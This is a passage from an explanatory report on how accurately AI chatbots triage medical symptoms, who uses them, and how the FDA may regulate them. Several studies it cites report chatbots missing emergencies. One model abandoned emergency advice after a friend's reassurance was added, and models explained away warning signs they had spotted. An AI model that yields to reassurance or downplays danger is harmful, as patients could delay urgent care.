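Physicians also disagree about the asthma case, which affects the headline result more than anything else. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients ChatGPT Health undertriaged. But the physician who reviewed answers for the Macquarie team thought an asthma patient who can still speak in full sentences could be seen within 24 to 48 hours. If that physician is right, the only clear misses are 5 of the 32 DKA responses, or about 16%.

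But format can't be the whole explanation. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for physicians that looks up medical sources. It undertriaged 12.5% of the emergencies, but none of those with test results. OpenEvidence and the six Macquarie models all did much better than ChatGPT Health under the same exam-style instructions, so the January product probably was worse at these cases. OpenEvidence was no better at recognising when people could stay at home, with 68.0% overtriage.

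### Whether chatbots ask before they advise

The Mount Sinai ban on the chatbot asking questions matters only if it would otherwise have asked one. In the Macquarie experiment, 37% of the free-text answers contained at least one question. Hua and colleagues tested more directly whether models recognise when they have too little information.

The 500 cases are adapted from existing medical conversations and written consultations, and each has up to three stages in which the patient reveals more. At each stage, the right step is to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a non-urgent visit, or recommend urgent care, which includes same-day care. In the main test, 11 models responded to 269 patient messages.

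When the right step was to ask the patient for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and practical raised this to 33.5%. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit straight away, which could end the conversation before the patient mentioned a symptom that would have changed the advice.

Many replies did several things at once. When someone wrote "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT advised sitting down and sipping water, listed the signs that call for an ambulance, and only then asked whether the room was spinning and whether the person could walk steadily. A dizzy reader might well stop reading before the questions. Hua and colleagues also limited replies to about 225 words, which may have cut off some questions at the end. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases, classified all the answers and was one of the 11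 models tested, so independent clinicians should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact percentages. Still, the shortage of questions fits the results of Google's SymptomAI trial, in which chatbots diagnosed better when they were instructed to ask questions.

### Reassurance from friends and family

People often report what others think of their symptoms. Some of the Mount Sinai variants included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and others included a false alarm. In the edge cases, these remarks increased how often ChatGPT Health changed its advice, from 3.3% of responses to 13.3%. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. The remarks did not significantly affect the advice in the clear cases.

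Other models can be more easily swayed. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the DKA case without test results, it recommended emergency care in all 8 variants without a remark but in only 1 of 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, and the remarks had no measurable effect on OpenEvidence. These are small samples, but the problem seems to vary by model, and users have no way to know how easily their model is swayed. Leaving out a relative's opinion does the patient no harm, since a doctor would want to hear the symptoms first.

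### Psychiatric emergencies

ChatGPT Health can display a banner that reads "Help is available" and links to 988, the American suicide and crisis lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared inconsistently. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had suicidal thoughts, had a method in mind and wanted help. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, which don't indicate how much danger the person is in.

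The researchers then tested seven scenarios, each with and without test results, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, roughly the reverse of the clinical risk. The text of a reply could still be adequate, as when ChatGPT Health always advised the 27-year-old to see a professional within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as one of two reasonable answers. But a person in crisis may need a phone number immediately, and a normal blood test should not be able to switch off a safety feature.

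AI models do better when they have a complete account and only have to choose a level of urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) tested them on 112 vignettes, written with an LLM's help, that covered problems such as psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal. The models undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 15.9%). The rate was 8.1% when measured against the consensus of a panel of clinicians. In many of the missed cases, the models identified a severe decline but rated it below an emergency because the person was not actively suicidal or violent. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake with asthma when it identified the warning sign but then explained it away.

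In 763 of the 786 mistakes, the models overtriaged, advising more urgent care than the patient needed. When a patient needed an assessment within a week, they chose that level only 19.6% of the time and usually advised something more urgent. The models that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to overtriage the most. The models ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in their cutoffs between levels, which suggests that a developer could adjust the balance between missed emergencies and overtriage without a more capable model.

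The 5.5% figure probably makes the tools look better than they are. LLMs wrote the patients' messages, which had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision. Few people in a psychiatric crisis would write such long, complete messages. The researchers tested the underlying models without the consumer apps' banners and other safeguards. Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings. Pairs of clinicians chose the same level 63.1% of the time, so some of the answers counted as errors are matters of opinion.

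### Warning signs missed in other settings

Back pain usually gets better by itself, but it can be a sign of cancer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, used the records of 160 outpatients in Beijing to test whether AI could send people with low back pain to the right department. With a full questionnaire, ChatGPT chose correctly for 93.1% of patients and DeepSeek for 90.6%. But for the 20 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that damages bone, ChatGPT was right only 60% of the time and DeepSeek 55%. The study deliberately included equal numbers of common and rare conditions, so an ordinary clinic would see a higher overall score and hardly notice the missed cancers.

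The worst result comes from Japan. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found that GPT-4o mini chose too mild a first action in at least 99.7% of responses to urgent cases. For a sudden severe headache, or swollen lips with throat discomfort, it most often chose self-care. This result needs a large caveat. The prompt told the model to behave as a layperson, so the test may partly measure the model's prediction of how an ordinary person would react. GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model.

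Results for emergencies are more reassuring when models are tested on ordinary cases. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 real descriptions that people had posted online to ask whether they needed care. Nearly every model recognised both emergencies every time, though two cases can't establish much. The best model gave the right advice 74% of the time, and newer models were no better on average. Most errors overstated the urgency, including 216 of the 217 made by GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode.

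Dedicated triage tools have a longer record with actual patients. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* gives undertriage rates of 2% to 17.2% and overtriage rates of 8% to 29%. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage, but most had fewer than a thousand cases and could easily have missed a rare one.

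### Missed emergencies among 1,000 users

Error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many users have an emergency. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, 20 of them have an emergency, and 600 could safely stay at home. At the Mount Sinai rate of 51.6%, the chatbot would miss about 10 of the 20 emergencies (20 × 0.516). At the 16.7% rate from the Macquarie replication, it would miss about 3. At an overtriage rate of 64.8%, it would send about 389 of the 600 to appointments they didn't need.

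Kopka and colleagues chose their 45 cases to reflect what people ask about online, so the cases can be used to check the assumed numbers. Two were emergencies and 13 called for self-care.

| Population of 1,000 users | Emergencies missed at 51.6% | Emergencies missed at 16.7% | Unneeded appointments at 64.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 20 emergencies, 600 who could stay at home | 10 | 3 | 389 |
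| Scaled up from the 45 cases: 44 emergencies, 289 who could stay at home | 23 | 7 | 187 |

The mix may be even more urgent on a dedicated symptom checker. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, report on Symptomate, a free tool from their company, Infermedica. Among about 11,000 users who answered a survey afterwards, the tool recommended an emergency department or an ambulance to roughly 23% and self-care to roughly 10%. Its advice may overstate how many were in danger.

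Missing ten emergencies does not mean a chatbot has caused ten deaths, because some of those patients would get worse and go to hospital anyway, and others would have stayed at home without it. If 8 of the 20 would have stayed at home without a chatbot, one that kept 10 at home would do slightly more harm than good, while one that kept 3 at home would help a lot. The vignette studies don't allow this comparison because they don't include anyone deciding alone. Developers also have their own reason to prefer overtriage, since a missed emergency can lead to a lawsuit over delayed care and an unneeded appointment rarely does.

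False alarms add up quickly because emergencies are rare. In the test by Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with the short instruction missed 9.8% of urgent cases and wrongly recommended urgent care in 16.5% of the others. At those rates, in the assumed population with 20 urgent cases, it would miss 2 of them and send 162 other people to urgent care unnecessarily. Gemini Pro missed 37.3% and raised false alarms in 6.0%, so it would miss 7 and send 59 unnecessarily. Only about one in ten of GPT-5.5's urgent warnings would be correct, but doctors accept an even lower proportion when they check emergency patients with chest pain for a heart attack.

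## Who gains access, and what people do after the chat

Advice about urgency helps only the people who ask for it and then act on it. The advocates' claim is also specifically about people who cannot easily see a doctor, so testing it means finding out how many users are in that position and how many of them then get care they would otherwise have missed.

### Who uses chatbots for health

In a poll of 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% had used AI for information or advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. KFF's June report found that by May, 29% were doing so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In January, OpenAI reported much higher use, citing its own survey in which three in five adults had used AI for their health or healthcare within three months. KFF's figure is safer to rely on because KFF recruits respondents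 at random and does not sell a chatbot.

Poorer people do not use chatbots for health more than others. About three in ten adults at every income level told KFF in May that they used them for this monthly. In the March poll, people without insurance were no more likely than insured people to have asked AI about their physical health, though twice as likely to have asked about their mental health (30% against 14%). But the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health, with higher shares among upper-income adults and college graduates.

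The reasons differ by income. The table shows the share of AI users in KFF's survey who called each of two obstacles a "major reason" for asking AI.

| Major reason | All users | Under 30 | 50 and older | Income under $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not afford to see a provider | 19% | 29% | 12% | 32% |
| No regular provider, or no appointment | 18% | 38% | 6% | about 25% |

A Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 found a steeper income gradient. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 32% of those in households earning under $24,000 had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

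These people are the best evidence for the access claim. They are a minority of users, but 19% of KFF's 32% is still about 6% of American adults, or some 16 million people. The age and income figures are rough because only 458 people in the poll had used AI for health.

Doctor's visits are free in Britain, but people there use chatbots for health advice too. *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a King's College London online survey of 2,093 adults, found that 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. Among those who used AI for health, a quarter gave long NHS waits as one of their top three reasons, and 39% had been unsure whether their problem was serious enough for a GP, which is a triage question. Use was lower in Australia in 2024, when about one adult in ten got health information from ChatGPT, according to a national survey cited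 in *Generative AI use before medical visits*.

Lower-income Americans are also less hopeful about medical AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 55% of upper-income adults but only 25% of lower-income adults expected AI in diagnosis and treatment to improve patients' health. Among lower-income adults, 41% expected it to make health worse. About three in ten of all adults thought AI could improve access to care, and 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment. Pew asked about AI in healthcare generally, not about chatbots used at home, but people who expect AI to harm patients are presumably less likely to follow its advice.

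### What people say they will do

The largest study of what users plan to do next covers 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom checker, between January and August 2025. Users chose between a fixed questionnaire and an LLM chat. Both ran on the same medical engine, so they differed mainly in how they asked questions and presented advice. Marecka and colleagues then invited users to say what they planned to do. The table shows the share who intended to follow the advice.

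| Advice | After the LLM chat | After the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Look after yourself at home | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| See a doctor | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Go to an emergency room | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Call an ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

Across both versions, Symptomate told 2,565 respondents to go to an emergency room or call an ambulance. Only 337 of them (13%) intended to follow its advice. Some of the others may have planned something similar, such as driving to hospital instead of calling an ambulance, and some may have rightly judged the tool too cautious. The study did not record where people lived, so it can't show how many were put off by cost or distance.

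People were much readier to accept advice to stay at home. Many of them probably meant to stay at home anyway, so the 85.4% does not measure the tool's influence. Still, if people mostly ignore advice to seek care and follow advice to stay at home, a chatbot that undertriages and overtriages equally often would keep more people from care they need than it sends to care they don't need.

The LLM chat seems to have done better with emergencies, roughly doubling the share of users who meant to seek emergency care. But 31.2% of chat users answered the survey, compared with 5.9% of questionnaire users, and only 54% of those who began a chat finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. The chat figures therefore come from an unusually persistent group. Infermedica ran this study of its own tool, and Marecka and colleagues warn that intentions are not the same as behaviour.

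### What people say they did

Surveys that ask what people have done give somewhat better evidence of behaviour. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about their mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Many of the rest presumably did not need a doctor.

In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked people whether there had been a time when what AI told them led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen". Of the 2,407 people who answered, 14% said yes.

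Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million American adults. That doesn't fit their article's statement that a quarter of Americans have used AI for health, because 14% of that quarter is only about 9 million adults. The 2,407 people are more than 40% of the sample, so Gallup probably also asked people who had only read an AI summary above their search results. Either figure implies millions of skipped visits in a month.

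In the British survey, 21% of those who used AI for health had at some time decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's response, while 76% said a chatbot had at some time encouraged them to seek it. In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, 22.3% had postponed a visit because AI reassured them and 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. These figures don't show whether chatbots increase or reduce demand for doctors.

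Skipping a visit is a gain if the person had a cold but dangerous if they had a blood clot. People who skip a visit usually can't tell which they had, and a survey of them can't show it either. Nor can a survey show whether the tests or procedures that 19% of Gallup's users said AI had helped them avoid were in fact unnecessary. The wording "otherwise would have seen" also requires people to guess what they would have done without the chatbot, and they may not remember accurately.

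### What researchers have observed

An experiment doesn't have to rely on people's memory of what they did. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports one in which researchers offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients and compared the care they received with that of the same physicians' other patients. Only 17.1% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Among users, it raised the likelihood of a diagnostic test by 16.1 percentage points and lowered that of a return visit within two weeks by 7 points.

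These two figures are estimates for the minority who took up the offer. Across everyone offered the chatbot, the change was about 3 points for tests and a little over 1 for return visits. The researchers attributed all of it to the people who used the tool, which is reasonable if the offer changed nothing for those who ignored it. A fall in return visits could mean that patients got better care the first time, or that they asked the chatbot instead of coming back. Because the patients already had a physician, the experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can change what happens in a consultation, but it doesn't show what a chatbot does for people who never reach one.

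Wu, Bao and Sharda (2026), in *Fewer Visits, Longer Stays*, found that hospital visits fell by 12.5% after hospitals built an LLM into their electronic records, while the median time patients spent there rose by 12.2%. They think the AI handled simple enquiries, so the patients who still came in had more serious cases. These hospitals ran the AI themselves and their staff could see the patient next, advantages that a public chatbot lacks.

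Few studies track what people do after consulting a chatbot about their health. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, reviewed 286 studies published up to July 2025 and found that most of the evidence came from grading chatbots' answers or asking people for their opinions. People took part in 149 of the studies, and about half of those had fewer than 100 participants. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, writes that medicine knows "next to nothing" about patients who use general chatbots on their own.

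### What a conversation cannot supply

A chatbot may correctly tell a woman with a swollen leg that she could have a blood clot, but someone still has to examine the leg and scan it. If there is a clot, she needs a prescription for a blood thinner and perhaps a referral to a specialist. A general chatbot can't provide any of these, and an insurer or hospital that requires a doctor's referral won't accept a chat transcript instead.

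Some services connect the conversation to care, and Marecka and colleagues cite two. In a large Australian health system, automated triage redirected more than half of the users who had planned an emergency room visit to less urgent services. A Portuguese health insurer that combined automated triage with live nurses reported the same for 48% of such users. An Infermedica researcher co-authored both the Portuguese study and the Symptomate paper, so the company had an interest in the result.

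These services have somewhere to send people, which probably makes their advice easier to follow. Symptomate's public website belongs to no health system, and most ChatGPT conversations also end with the advice. But the Australian and Portuguese figures count people who moved to less urgent care, so they measure relief for crowded hospitals. Measuring wider access would mean counting people who had planned to stay at home but were then seen by a nurse or doctor. The NHS could produce that figure for its app's triage tool, because it will have records of both the advice and what happened afterwards.

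Connected medical records raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A person who has never had a regular doctor has little history to connect, and will get more generic answers from the same free product than someone who has seen the same doctor for twenty years.

### Unequal answers

The quality of the advice may also depend on who is asking. Yafei Si and Gang Chen of the University of Melbourne tested ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbots ERNIE Bot and DeepSeek on simulated patients with common complaints such as chest tightness and wheezing. They kept the symptoms the same and changed the patient's age, sex, income, place of residence and insurance. *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* (Si and Chen, 2025) reports that all three chatbots diagnosed more accurately than primary care doctors, but recommended unnecessary tests in more than 90% of cases and inappropriate drugs in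 more than half. For a patient wheezing from asthma, they sometimes recommended antibiotics or an expensive CT scan.

Older and wealthier patients were more likely to receive the extra tests and prescriptions. The tests were unnecessary, so the poorer patients in these cases arguably received better care. But a model that recommends more tests for wealthier patients may fail to recommend tests that poorer patients need. Overprescribing also does more harm where pharmacies sell antibiotics without a prescription, because patients can act on the model's advice without a doctor's approval.

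The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health found no clear effect of race or sex on triage. Language may matter more, but researchers have tested it less. Oxford's participants lived in the UK, Google's Boston trial required fluent English, and the Symptomate study included only people who used the English version. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance*, a survey in several countries, found that 58.2% of participants used chatbots to identify early symptoms. It warns that models trained mostly on Western data may give Arab users culturally inappropriate answers, but it did not test this. Accuracy figures from English-language studies may well be too high for people who type in Arabic or Swahili.

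### Evidence from low- and middle-income countries

The scarcity argument is strongest where there are fewest doctors, and the best-known study from such a place is Kenyan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes an AI tool used at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, a low-cost chain. The tool used an OpenAI model and worked inside the clinics' electronic records. It checked clinicians' notes during visits and alerted them to likely mistakes, leaving them to decide what to do. Physicians reviewed a sample of records from the study's 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

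The AI in this study helped clinicians and did not advise patients directly. The patients had already reached a clinic, where staff examined them, ordered tests and could dispense drugs. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they felt afterwards. OpenAI took part in the research. The result is encouraging for AI as a check on overstretched staff in poor countries, but the study did not test a free chatbot used by a villager two hours from the nearest clinic.

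Evidence about patients who use AI on their own in these countries is weaker. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked AI about their symptoms. Many had used it to judge how serious a problem was, look after themselves in the meantime, and prepare for a consultation. In a follow-up survey of 546 people, those who rated the AI's explanations highly also tended to report participating more in consultations and trusting their doctors more. But Ding and Wang recruited respondents through an online panel and included only people who had seen a clinician in the previous six months, which excluded the people for whom AI is supposed to replace a missing doctor.

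### What is known of real harm

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and then began to hallucinate. He had bromide poisoning, which is now rare but was common a century ago, when bromide was an ordinary sedative.

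The doctors never saw the man's conversation with the chatbot. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, the answer gave bromide as a substitute for chloride without a specific health warning, though it included a note that context mattered. Bromide is a sensible answer if the question is about cleaning products. Nobody can establish whether the man told the chatbot that he meant to eat the substitute, so it is hard to say how much of the fault lay with the answer and how much with the question.

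One case shows that such harm can happen, but not how often. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to divide the number of people harmed by the number who asked for advice. They can't count the people harmed, because a doctor first has to learn that a chatbot was involved. In the Saudi survey, 66.3% of respondents had not told their doctor or other health professional that they used AI. Regulators' injury databases also depend on someone making that connection, and lawsuits include only the alleged harms that families took to a lawyer. The number who asked is just as uncertain, because OpenAI's totals combine questions about symptoms with questions about diet and insurance. Even with both counts, researchers would also need to know what the same people would have done without the chatbot.

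So many people use ChatGPT for health advice that published cases are a very poor guide to how often it harms them. If its advice seriously harmed one in a million of its 300 million weekly health users, that would be 300 people a week worldwide, and doctors might write up one or two of those cases a year. That rate is hypothetical, and the true one could be far higher or lower without any visible change in the medical journals. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the case reports as isolated instances and finds very little evidence connecting AI misinformation to clinical harm. This shortage of evidence is not reassuring, because researchers have measured so little.

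Users' own reports are of limited help. In the Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. People can ignore advice they recognise as unsafe, so that figure mostly leaves out the dangerous answers, which are the ones users don't recognise. The benefits are just as hard to count. OpenAI's story of the woman in Indonesia who went to hospital in time is a single case, and nobody knows how many others there are.

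### What a free user gives up

Many people give AI tools their medical information despite concerns about privacy. In KFF's March poll, 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. That is 13% of all American adults. Among all adults, 77% were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Among those who had uploaded theirs, 65% were concerned, but only a quarter were very concerned. Someone with a worrying lab result and a three-week wait for an appointment may reasonably decide that an explanation is worth the risk.

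Sharing a medical record with a chatbot is harder to undo than asking it a question. The record can contain a name, a date of birth, diagnoses and drugs, and sometimes facts about relatives who never agreed to share them. In the United States the main health privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them, but generally not a technology company to which patients send their own records. Mostly the company's own privacy policy and general consumer law protect those records. OpenAI narrowed its promise about training between January and July 2026.

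Someone who only wants a result explained can type "ferritin 400, man, 52" instead of uploading the whole report. The explanation will be much the same, and the company will learn far less about them. Naheed Ali, a Miami physician interviewed in Newsweek's *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), warns against pasting in results with a name attached.

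## When the law treats a chatbot as a medical device

In the United States, the European Union and Britain, whether a regulator has checked a chatbot that interprets blood tests depends on whether the law counts it as a medical device. This usually depends on its intended use, the purpose its maker gives it. Two chatbots can therefore give a patient the same answer even though a regulator has reviewed only one of them.

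### The American test

The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. Software can qualify, and AgencyIQ's *What does the advent of generative AI mean for the FDA* explains that an AI algorithm can be a device in itself, part of one, or a type of device that the FDA exempts from regulation.

The FDA judges what a maker intends from the product's labelling, its advertising and the company's other statements, and can also consider how the company designs and sells the product. A disclaimer is evidence of intent but is not conclusive, though in practice the maker's own claims matter most.

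In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including some that supports health professionals' decisions. To qualify, this decision-support software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as a patient's record or a guideline. It must give its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them rather than rely mainly on the software. This exclusion therefore doesn't cover software that advises patients, however clearly it explains its recommendations.

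Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under its general wellness policy, the FDA leaves alone low-risk products that make only wellness claims, such as many sleep trackers.

A product can be a device and still avoid review, because the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules against low-risk devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that whether a software function is a device is a separate question from whether the FDA will oversee it. Under its mobile app policy, the FDA has for years chosen not to enforce its rules against software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a provider. Many older symptom checkers fit that description, so companies could offer lists of possible diagnoses without FDA review long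 before chatbots.

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the FDA issued new versions of its policies on decision support and general wellness. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a professional a single recommendation as a device. The new guidance leaves such software unregulated when only one option is clinically appropriate. The new wellness policy gives makers of wearables more room to report measurements such as blood pressure, as long as they don't claim a medical use. Neither policy extended the exclusion for professionals' software to software that advises patients.

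The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in its intended use, technology and performance. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 1,450 AI devices have been authorised since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, and found no sign that any of them uses generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

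UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, is the one borderline case. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as an LLM that handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared. Even counting UpDoc, the FDA has not authorised anything resembling a general chatbot that diagnoses patients.

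### The same answer from two products

Suppose a man of 55 types that his chest has felt tight since lunch and asks whether this is serious. Two products tell him, in identical words, that it is probably indigestion and that he should rest and see a doctor if it lasts until tomorrow. One is a general chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis, and the other is an app whose maker sells it as a way to detect heart disease.

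| Step in the test | General chatbot with a disclaimer | App sold to detect heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Does the maker intend it to diagnose or treat disease? | No, according to the maker | Yes, according to the maker's advertising |
| Does the exclusion for professionals' software apply? | No, because the user is a patient | No, because the user is a patient |
| Does the wellness exclusion apply? | Not to this answer | No |
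| Likely result | No FDA review | A device that needs FDA authorisation before sale |

The advice is equally dangerous in both cases if the man is having a heart attack. The chatbot doesn't qualify for either exclusion, and it stays outside the FDA's review only because of the first row.

A regulator could also challenge OpenAI on the first row. Its fine print rules out diagnosis, but its publicity includes the story of the Indonesian woman whose family got possible diagnoses from ChatGPT. The FDA could argue that advertising this use shows that OpenAI intends it. OpenAI could reply that the family used the answer to decide to see a doctor, who made the diagnosis. Two days after the launch, McCarty (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that professional use of the product could make OpenAI a target for the FDA.

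The app's maker could probably avoid review by calling the product a "heart health companion" and adding a disclaimer, without changing how the software works. A company that openly sells a diagnostic tool pays for testing, while a rival that describes similar software more cautiously can release it immediately.

### The case for closing the gap and the case for leaving it

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Gary Weissman and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave two LLMs the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device, then asked for help with clinical scenarios. The models still readily gave the kind of advice that would make a product a device, particularly in emergencies. This does not make them devices in law, because legal status depends on the maker's purpose and the researchers tested the models' answers. But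 it suggests that instructions alone can't reliably keep a general model's output within the non-device criteria.

Critics see the same problem in mental health. The research institute Data & Society argues in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) that LLMs regularly work as mental health tools whatever their developers call them. It accuses many developers of deliberately presenting their products as wellness or companionship tools to avoid device rules. Consumers may also be unable to tell a product that needs FDA approval from a wellness app that doesn't, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

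The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) makes the opposite case. It argues that mental health chatbots are not devices because they offer general coping skills and mindfulness exercises, don't claim to treat any condition, and don't tailor medical interventions to the user. It adds that the FDA already regulates products marketed as treatments, such as Rejoyn, so the costs of regulating the rest would be hard to justify.

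This reply is quite persuasive for medical information in general. Books and websites also explain diseases, and if the law looked only at how people use a product, a search engine could count as a medical device. If device rules applied to every health question, a company might refuse to answer them, and some patients would lose the only advice they had.

The reply is much weaker for the man with the tight chest, because answering "Is this chest pain serious?" requires a judgement about one person's symptoms at one moment, whereas "What does ferritin measure?" has the same answer for everyone. Reason's description of products that don't tailor their advice also fits a breathing exercise better than a chatbot with access to the user's medical records.

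Legislators have not settled when a chatbot counts as a medical device. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, reports more than 200 state statutes on AI across 48 states. Most deal with transparency, consumer protection or child safety. A December 2025 executive order also lets the Justice Department challenge state AI laws it considers a problem. The centre therefore thinks the FDA has a crucial role in regulating health chatbots.

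### The FDA's two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper does not change any policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. In its press release, the FDA (2026) linked the paper to a Trump administration priority of getting AI medical products to market faster.

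The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each software function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on it:

1. Information that does not direct anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
2. Information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
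3. Action that a health professional supervises.
4. Fully autonomous action.

The other axis is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than software that autonomously orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Innolitics reports two of the paper's examples of software that only gives information, in which advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high.

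The FDA would judge how directive a chatbot's answer is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA also asks how to treat conversations that begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions, as many chatbot conversations about symptoms do.

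The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for clinicians, because patients may be less able to tell whether an answer is reliable (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The Oxford experiment and Afolabi's small study of lay readers both support this concern. The FDA would count both undertriage and overtriage as harms, which should stop a maker from passing a safety test with software that sends everyone to hospital.

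Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. On this reading, independence is a proxy for likelihood, because fewer people check what an independent system does. The proxy is imperfect. An informational chatbot that is often wrong could easily hurt more people than an autonomous system that is almost always right, so someone would still have to measure error rates.

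The FDA's paper also does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to chatbots, because nobody can test a chatbot on every message it might receive. The approach is similar to how medical schools and licensing bodies assess new doctors, who are examined on a sample of knowledge and skills and then practise under supervision.

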